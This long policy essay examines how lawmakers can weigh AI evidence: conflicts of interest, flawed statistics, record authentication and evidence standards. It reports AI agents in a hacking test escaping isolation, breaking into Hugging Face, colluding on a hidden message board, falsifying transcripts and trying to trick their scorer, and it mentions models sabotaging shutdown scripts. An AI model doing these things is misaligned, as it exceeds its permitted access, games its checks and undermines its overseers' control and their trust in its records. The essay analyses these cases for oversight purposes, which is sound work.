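Counting all kinds of sources, 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8 percent of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. An official who sees the same finding in several long comments should therefore check whether one organization produced it.

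Tran and colleagues' figures show that universities cite their own research far more often than businesses do, although the paper's discussion says that business commenters do so most often. Companies stand out because nearly two-thirds of their own research that they cited had not passed peer review. Universities' lead may be exaggerated, since the author of a research article is easier to identify than the author of a web page.

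Earlier scholars had warned that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical material, but the researchers found little support for this in the comments. They interpret the low citation counts as "clear evidence" that companies act as advocates. This goes too far, because they did not examine what each citation was for or what the websites contained, and a company might offer its own test results without citing anyone. They also left out supplementary attachments, including any technical reports. The counts also cannot show whether the evidence changed any rule, or what companies told officials in private meetings.

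### The 80 percent ransomware claim

A university's name can make unreviewed work look more reliable than it is. In April 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management posted a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, in which Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors were affiliated with MIT, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper urged executives to adopt AI-based defenses.

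The figure came from 2,811 attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. The authors attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to criminal groups that they said used AI. Their table lists eight such groups, beginning with LockBit at 815 attacks and RansomHub at 548, and the eight totals add up to 2,272. So they counted every attack by a group they had labeled an AI user, and all 815 LockBit attacks would count as driven by AI even if LockBit had only used a chatbot to write one email.

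Some of the labels had weak support. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the authors cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025," a year that fell after the period they studied. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread by ordinary automated code. The totals for two of the groups are swapped between the text and the table.

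The claim circulated for months. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article in a trade publication, described the statistic as "based on comprehensive, real-world data." After security researchers read the paper, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, called its findings "almost complete nonsense," according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

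Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the main points were that criminals were using AI more and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the paper's subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven." A competent reviewer would probably have objected, since anyone who reads the table and asks how the authors counted can see the flaw.

The 80 percent figure does not appear to have reached any law or official report. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025), published in October, instead cited IBM's figure that one in six data breaches that year involved AI-driven attacks. That figure measures something different. Using it avoided a bad statistic, but IBM also sells security services, so the conflict of interest remains.

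### Who pays, and who grants access?

Safe Security had a reason to make a threat look large. AI developers' interests are harder to predict. A company that tests its own model usually benefits if the model looks safe, just as TrueAllele's developer benefited from favorable studies of his software. But an alarming result can also help the company by making its model look powerful or its researchers look candid. So a lawmaker can't correct for the conflict of interest by assuming that every company understates the risk.

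Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one reason to be gentle, but a developer can still decline to invite a harsh evaluator back. It can also attach conditions to access, as OpenAI has done with METR. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report is good evidence that its need for access hasn't silenced it, but it is harder to know which criticisms other evaluators have softened.

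Funding can also go undisclosed until after results are announced. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced a record score on it, and Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but people judging the score should have known about the arrangement from the start.

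Advocacy groups and their donors also have interests. A group that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise more after a frightening demonstration. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that prepares demonstrations for policymakers, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Palisade's concern about losing control of AI is a reason for somebody who doesn't share it to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make the experiment wrong.

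Researchers at Google DeepMind did so a few weeks later, using Palisade's setup. They found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. They concluded that confusion about conflicting instructions explained the behavior better than a wish to survive. Google sells AI models, so its researchers had an interest in that conclusion. Palisade then tested clearer instructions and reported that several models still sometimes interfered. This exchange was useful whether or not either side was neutral, because each could run the other's test.

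In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's researchers criticized two OpenAI models for going along with simulated misuse, but found that a third, o3, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. The finding about o3 is more convincing from a competitor than it would be from OpenAI. Courts apply similar reasoning when they admit some out-of-court statements because the speaker had so much to lose by making them.

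Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan publicly before they see the results, stops them from running many tests and then presenting the most striking one as the one they had meant to run. It doesn't suit the first stage of a study like the blackmail experiment, when researchers kept changing a prompt to see what would happen. But they could then settle on a final prompt, register it along with a list of the models they will test, and report every result.

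### What could stand in for general acceptance?

Courts disagreed about which specialists' acceptance counts for DNA software, and AI risk raises the same problem. The specialists might be the engineers who build models, the smaller group who study how models misbehave, or experts on the particular harm, such as virologists. Politics makes this worse. Alexander Furnas and others, in a study cited by Tran and colleagues, examined the research used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties, and found that both sides cited only 5 percent of the papers in common.

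An expert panel could assess all of the research and report what most of the field accepts. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to this for AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The experts describe where they disagree and do not recommend policies.

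The report is most useful on methods. It concludes that tests done before a model's release do not reliably predict how the model will behave in real use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A lawmaker who watches a staged experiment can therefore cite a broad group of experts, not just the developer's critics, for the view that the result may not carry over to real use. The report is much less useful for judging whether a particular experiment was sound. It also goes out of date quickly, since the second edition predates Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

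The United Nations has set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose yearly reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United States had also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. These decisions don't make the science worse, but they give members of Congress who distrust these bodies an easy reason to ignore them.

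### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

American judges have had a consensus guide to scientific evidence for more than 30 years. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, produces the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the National Academies. Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* quotes law school dean David Faigman as calling such an "independent, neutral resource" invaluable. The edition published on December 31, 2025, contained new chapters on AI and climate science.

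On January 29, 2026, Republican attorneys general from 27 states demanded that the Center withdraw the climate chapter because they considered it biased against fossil fuel companies. Some of them had also asked lawmakers to investigate the Center and possibly cut its funding, according to E&E News' *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*. The Center dropped the chapter about a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, announced this in a one-sentence letter, too short to identify a scientific error.

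The National Academies kept the chapter on their website until August. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that they removed it after President Trump threatened their funding. According to *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* (Mogensen), the National Academy of Sciences said that questions about how the chapter was developed called for an independent review. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who wrote the chapter, had replied in February that scientists and judges had reviewed it under the same standards as every other chapter.

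Their defense was true but incomplete, and emails that House Judiciary Committee staff released in September revealed a serious problem. *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) describes the emails in detail. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger, a Columbia lawyer who also worked with a firm suing fossil fuel companies, to write the chapter. In March 2023 the Center told Burger that the committee overseeing the manual thought his authorship inadvisable because of his lawsuits. He agreed not to be an author but kept contributing to the drafts, as he put it, "behind the scenes."

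Pielke had earlier calculated that more than 40 percent of the text on linking extreme weather to climate change came, word for word or lightly edited, from a 2020 article that Burger wrote as lead author with Wentz and Horton. A footnote in the chapter acknowledged the article. Pielke is a longtime critic of this kind of research, and the emails came from a Republican investigation, so he and the investigators both had reasons to present the episode harshly. But the Center's decision about Burger and his continued involvement are documented in the emails themselves.

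None of this shows that the chapter was scientifically wrong. ProPublica's reporters, in an article reposted as TagTeam's *FJC*, wrote that the chapter acknowledged uncertainty and generally reflected the conclusions of the UN's climate panel. The American Geophysical Union called for its return in *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions*. ProPublica also pointed out that removing the whole chapter left judges without official guidance on basic climate science while two climate cases were before the Supreme Court. A narrower remedy would have been for new authors to rewrite the sections on attribution, where Burger's lawsuits gave him the most direct interest.

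A scientific panel on AI could fail in either way. Many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, own shares in those companies, or have campaigned to restrict the models. Excluding all of them would leave a panel with much less expertise, so it would have to manage their conflicts openly. Burger disclosed his conflict and the manual's overseers made a sensible decision about it, but readers didn't know that he had kept editing. A panel that publishes its conflict decisions and names everyone who works on a draft would give opponents less to discover later. Such openness would not protect it from a president or legislature that can cut its funding over its conclusions.

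## Can the records behind a demonstration be trusted and re-examined?

Outside reviewers of an AI test or incident usually depend on records that the developer made and kept. Before a court considers what a record proves, the side offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. A witness might testify that they took a photograph, or an engineer might explain how a server produces its logs and why they are accurate. The other side can still argue to the jury that the record is false.

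Chain of custody is the documented history of who has held a piece of evidence, which helps show that nobody has swapped or altered it. It matters a great deal in drug cases because bags of white powder look much alike. The officer who seizes the bag seals and labels it, and everyone who handles it later signs for it. If a signature is missing, judges often admit the evidence anyway and let the jury decide how much the gap matters.

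Rule 902 lists records that don't need a live witness to authenticate them. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify in writing that a reliable electronic process produced a record, or that a digital copy is identical to the original. The other side must get notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. The certificate shows only where the record came from, so a log that really came from a company's servers can still give a misleading picture of what happened.

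### What an AI record needs to include

A saved conversation is not enough for an outsider to re-examine an AI test, because small changes in the setup can change the result.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may update a model without changing its public name, so a later test may use a different model |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and all other prompts | Nobody can tell whether the testers asked for the behavior |
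| Tools, and what they returned | A web page that the model read may have changed or disappeared |
| Settings, including randomness and any safeguards the testers switched off | The tested model may behave differently from the one the public uses |
| Every run, including failures | Twelve bad runs could be 12 out of 20 or 12 out of 2,000 |
| The grader and its instructions | Another grader might count the same run as harmless |
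| A cryptographic hash of the logs | Nobody can tell whether someone edited them later |

Anthropic's published code for the blackmail experiment covers much of this list. The April workshop for House members fails the first row because its models are unnamed. A complete record lets outsiders check what happened in the original test, but they may not be able to repeat it, because companies retire old models.

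A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Anyone who has the original hash can check whether the file they receive has changed by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Suppose a model misbehaved in 12 runs, and a tester saves a file containing only that number. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the file into a 64-character string beginning 6b51d431. If somebody later changes the 12 to a 2, the string begins d4735e3a. The same method works on a log with a million lines. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

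The tester has to store the original hash somewhere outside the tester's control, such as in a regulator's files, because a tester who controls both the log and the hash can edit the log and calculate a new hash. Checking the hash also won't detect an entry that was already false when the hash was calculated. Nor will it detect a run that the tester left out from the start, although registering the planned number of runs in advance would help with that.

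### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got online on July 8, found publicly exposed login credentials, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

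*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

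The two reports agree on the main events, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both rely on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own. Hugging Face's records are better confirmation because OpenAI didn't control them. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing access then.

The reports differ more about why the agents did it. OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their tasks, and wrote that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The attack grew mainly out of their search for information that would help them trick the automatic scorer into passing them. OpenAI discusses this kind of cheating among its lessons from the incident,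 but a lawmaker who read only its introduction might think the models were too persistent at their assigned tasks, rather than trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI's report is the better source on what happened before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that someone or something had taken control of the software store, took it offline, preserved its storage and resumed testing on July 7.

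These facts are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. But OpenAI also wrote that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response at the time. That statement protects the leaders, and outsiders would need the company's internal messages to check it.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 because a model first gained administrator control of the software store on the first date and the final significant attack on Hugging Face happened on the last. Those dates are sensible for studying the attack itself, but they leave out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' continuing break-in at OpenAI after July 13.

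The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The investigators found that it had, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agreement excluded other useful questions, such as how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its response was adequate.

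OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report except the investigation's general scope and terms. It removed details about how it had trained and used the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. It also limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about their answers to the seven questions, but it doesn't cover questions they weren't asked.

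The investigators' access improved as they asked for more. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the second visit, a check showed that these transcripts held only about 30 percent of the agents' messages about the attack. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only on that last visit that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. Such transcripts could still pass Rule 901 as genuine OpenAI records, and a hash of the finished files would have matched.

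To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six, which suggests they had nearly all the relevant agents. But parts of many transcripts were missing, and they estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. A congressional committee that receives a large collection of records could ask for a similar check.

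The chain of custody also had a gap. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator control of the system holding it. The investigators saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted or edited messages and thought significant tampering unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. Instances of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. The model once missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and once reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its output also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it described. When one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face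 with an innocent-sounding description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

The investigators checked excerpts by hand but had to accept much of the model's output. They found no lies in it, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any. Another company's model might have been a better choice because it would be less likely to share the agents' habits, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. The report's large counts, such as the 700 attackers, are probably more reliable than its accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

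### Why both sides accepted these terms

OpenAI withheld most of the redacted material as intellectual property. In early August, it told the investigators that reconstructing all the data they wanted would take substantial extra time. The investigators offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI later produced most of the missing data. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail or give outsiders access.

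The investigators wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that these concerns had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but stood by their conclusions. Their worry is realistic while access remains voluntary. But readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter if OpenAI had been legally obliged to cooperate. (Whether laws should require incident reports and audits is a separate question.)

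### The evidence in the Senate

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry with a letter to Sam Altman on September 9. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report and called its handling of the test "reckless." CyberScoop reported that Hawley also thought the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. He asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions by October 1.

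The complaint about visibility is largely right, since the agreement put much of the period before and after the attack out of scope. The complaint about redactions is harder to judge because the investigators' assurance covers their own report but not OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company can say how important the missing details are. At least one known omission, how OpenAI trained the main model, would matter to anyone trying to prevent a similar attack.

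Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked OpenAI for the logs themselves. On August 31, the company replied by directing him to its presentation, blog post and reports, and to the METR and Redwood investigation. Casar answered in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs." Reports are much easier to read than thousands of pages of raw transcripts, but Casar couldn't use them to check whether their authors had left something out.

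Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline for the records. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), so the senators heard about the break-in mainly from Chris Painter, METR's president. Painter was not one of the three investigators, but he could explain their findings and answer questions about them.

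Painter told the senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious plan to cheat on the tests. According to Liu's article, he testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, but the investigators had written "tens of thousands." Either Painter or the reporter may have simplified the number. METR published his full written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), so a staff member who needs the figure can compare the documents instead of relying on a news story.

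The records senators need depend on the law they want to write. Hawley suggested holding AI companies to the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it was careful, so proof that OpenAI's agents caused the damage would be nearly enough to hold the company liable. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to consider such a rule when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under an ordinary negligence rule, an injured party would also have to show that OpenAI had been careless. The decision not to stop testing on June 27 could matter more to that question than anything the agents wrote to each other.

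A complete and authentic record may still be hard for people to understand. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems might communicate in a form that humans couldn't clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said developers could train other models to translate it, but called this a "very brittle solution." Outsiders would also have to check the translation.

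Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, the day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government must evaluate systemic failures. These would include OpenAI's decisions about safeguards and staffing, which were largely outside the investigators' scope. A congressional committee can subpoena a company that refuses a written request, although enforcing a subpoena can take a long time.

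### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues treat the disputes over the source code of DNA software as part of a wider "privatization of proof," in which a private company controls the evidence that its opponents need even to justify asking for it. They list seven kinds of access that AI companies usually have and their opponents in court lack. The outside investigators at OpenAI got only some of these.

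| Kind of access | What it lets an outsider do | What the METR and Redwood investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run new tests | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Data | See what the model learned from | Training was out of scope |
| Documentation | Learn why the developer made its choices | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Logs | See what the system did in use | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files |
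| Expertise | Know what to ask for and interpret it | Their own, plus help from OpenAI's staff |
| Computing power | Analyze large amounts of data or repeat experiments | About $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Infrastructure | Use the developer's own tools and systems | No direct access, but they could request data |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the agents to see whether they would attack again. The logs partly made up for this because they recorded what hundreds of agents had done.

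Cen and colleagues rely on this kind of substitution in a three-part test for judges. In step 1, the judge considers whether the outsider needs more access. The request fails if the outsider can already prove the claim, or if even the company's own access wouldn't be enough to prove it.

Step 2 compares the request with a baseline, the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the legal claim. For each, the judge divides the benefit to the outsider by the risk to the company. The benefit is roughly what the outsider would have to spend to get equivalent access independently, and the risk reflects the size and likelihood of a possible loss. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.

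For example, suppose a publisher claims that a model copied its articles. As a baseline, the publisher needs to question the model. If that access is worth $200,000 to the publisher and creates an expected loss of $100,000 for the developer, the ratio is 2. Searching the training data might be worth $900,000 and create an expected loss of $300,000, so this request passes with a ratio of 3. A full copy of the model might be worth $50 million but create an expected loss of $100 million, so this request fails with a ratio of 0.5.

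In Step 3, the company can propose a substitute, such as a limited search, if the substitute would be equally useful as evidence and wouldn't lower the ratio. It can also keep the material secret and let the court draw an unfavorable conclusion from its absence.

The test would at least make judges consider options between full access and none. The arithmetic in Step 2 is less convincing. It measures how much access would cost to duplicate, not how much it would reveal, so expensive but only slightly informative access could score well. The company also knows the most about its own risks and has a reason to exaggerate them, which brings back some of the problem the test is supposed to solve.

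### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. In Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case, Meta said it kept the mix of training data for one of its models secret for competitive reasons. A rival could save time and money by copying a successful mix. A judge can reduce that risk with a confidentiality order, as the New Jersey appeals court wanted for TrueAllele's code. Cen and colleagues would count the risk of a leak in Step 2, but wouldn't let confidentiality override everything else, because companies could then use it to block almost any request.

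Privacy is a stronger objection when the records come from ordinary users. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations even when users had deleted them, and OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. A judge later required it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This gives users some protection, although people sometimes identify themselves in what they write. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the Hugging Face transcripts, which mostly record agents working on a test, though OpenAI would still need to protect credentials and any private data the agents found.

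Security is the best argument against publishing those transcripts, because they describe a successful attack in detail and other hackers could learn from them. But that risk doesn't justify keeping them from qualified investigators. OpenAI let the METR and Redwood team read them unredacted at its offices, and Congress could arrange similar access for committee staff with technical help.

Controlled access creates its own custody problems. In the Times case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for the publishers' lawyers to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on this work, their programs and search results were erased from one machine. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the publishers had used the system. A regular backup held by a neutral party would have prevented much of that dispute.

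Another court may have to decide who can see OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company under California's computer-access law, according to Liu. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." Under Step 1, the group might not need the transcripts to show that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, because OpenAI has publicly said they did. But if the case depends on what OpenAI's staff knew before July 8, the group would have a much better argument for seeing the internal messages.

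## Should courtroom tests apply to lawmaking at all?

Congress could hold every AI demonstration to the test a judge applies to an expert's method, and refuse to act on any that failed. Many researchers, investors and politicians want something close to this and usually call it evidence-based AI policy. Their critics reply that lawmakers who wait for courtroom-quality proof will often act too late. People on both sides tend to confuse the quality of the evidence with how much of it a lawmaker needs before acting.

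### The case for a high bar

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Rep. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the members as writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or create weapons. They allowed that the risks might justify precaution, but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

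The letter's account of the evidence was fair at the time. Even Transformer, which criticized this line of argument, conceded soon after the veto that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a bioweapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and researchers have linked AI tools to real attacks. These developments make the subject much less hypothetical, though neither involved the kind of mass-casualty weapon the letter was about.

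People who want a high standard of evidence worry most about laws that are costly and hard to undo. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumors arose through a process that doesn't occur in people, but the label requirement lasted until 2000. An AI law could likewise stay in force after its evidence had been discredited, especially if companies that had paid to comply wanted to keep it because it kept out smaller rivals.

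Demonstrations make this worse because they are vivid and because interested parties choose what to show. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, have a more basic objection. They argue that estimating the chance of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing rules until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems." Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do, the same idea as uplift but applied to every kind of harm. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, but the comparison is sound, because a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found is a poor reason for a new law.

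A regulator has to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a web search, and not just with the model before it. If each new model helps an attacker 10 percent more than the last, each increase looks small, but ten of them multiply the help by about 2.6.

The most careful statement of the high-bar position came from 17 researchers in 2024, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford as lead author. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy," the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard." This leaves room for more tentative measures based on weaker evidence. A longer version appeared in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that an immediate problem was deciding what counts as credible evidence. He explained that health officials may rely on randomized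 trials, while economic officials accept forecasts. AI policy has no such settled convention, so two people can both demand credible evidence and mean different things.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a biased sample, so lawmakers who act only on it will keep neglecting the same dangers. For example, companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, users found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's web-browsing assistant, sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it.

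Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a demographic group and easily test whether the training worked. Subtler prejudice, in the words and ideas that a model associates with different people, often survives such training and is harder to detect. If a legislature waited for clean measurements, it would address the insults first and might never address the subtler prejudice.

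Casper and colleagues also warn that a good record can mislead people about a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine clean flights can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 28 percent, and the same reasoning applies to clean test runs of an AI model. But Challenger is a better example of a misplaced burden of proof than of missing evidence. Its engineers had direct warnings, because hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier shuttle flights. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the night before the launch, managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe.

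The best-known part of the argument concerns tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." The principle is sensible, but Congress already had that evidence. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research but were publicly calling for more studies.

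Casper and colleagues put that testimony next to Lofgren's letter and a 1990 paper against climate action, remove the identifying words, and ask readers to guess which is which. The exercise shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that Lofgren did. The same sentence can be right about one risk and wrong about another, and in 2024 nobody had data on AI catastrophes comparable to the studies of smokers' deaths. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which delay turned out badly, rather than cases like saccharin, in which it turned out well.

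Transformer suggests that asking what evidence would be enough is a fairer way to tell a serious demand for evidence from a delaying tactic. Someone who wants better evidence can describe a test result that would justify a particular rule, while someone who wants no rule will find this difficult. The 2024 article did set out four milestones, but Casper and colleagues found them too vague to guide anyone. The first was a taxonomy of risks, which a published database of AI risks had arguably already provided.

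They also complained that the article didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. The version in Science lists several authors' ties. Readers should have known about them, but the ties don't refute the argument, which anyone can assess without private data.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is also one-sided about bias, since it mostly covers why the evidence understates danger. Safety researchers look for alarming behavior and publish the most striking examples, as Anthropic did when it rewrote a prompt until Claude misbehaved. If evidence can be biased in both directions, lawmakers can't correct for this by demanding less of it. They need evidence that interested parties haven't selected, and the most useful part of the paper is about how to get it.

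### Process and substantive regulation

Process regulation requires disclosure, testing, record-keeping or reporting without limiting what a company may build. Substantive regulation restricts or forbids a system, a capability or a use. Requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. By these definitions, Congress replaced a substantive rule on saccharin with a process rule, so the mistake did much less harm.

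Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because if nobody knows how dangerous AI models are, developers should have to test them and report what they find. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

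Unless the law requires a company to assess and document risks, it may prefer not to know about them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later show the document to a jury. In Grimshaw v. Ford, a case about a Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision, Ford's own crash tests helped prove that the company had known about the danger. An executive could conclude that it's safer to run fewer tests or keep fewer notes.

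The paper calls the downside of one process rule, registration above a cost or computing threshold, "practically negligible," because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is reasonable for registration, but an outside assessment costs far more, and a small developer would feel the expense more than Google would. The two kinds of rule can also overlap. Senator Mark Warner's proposal to require access to new models 45 days before release is a process rule, but it could delay a product by more than a month.

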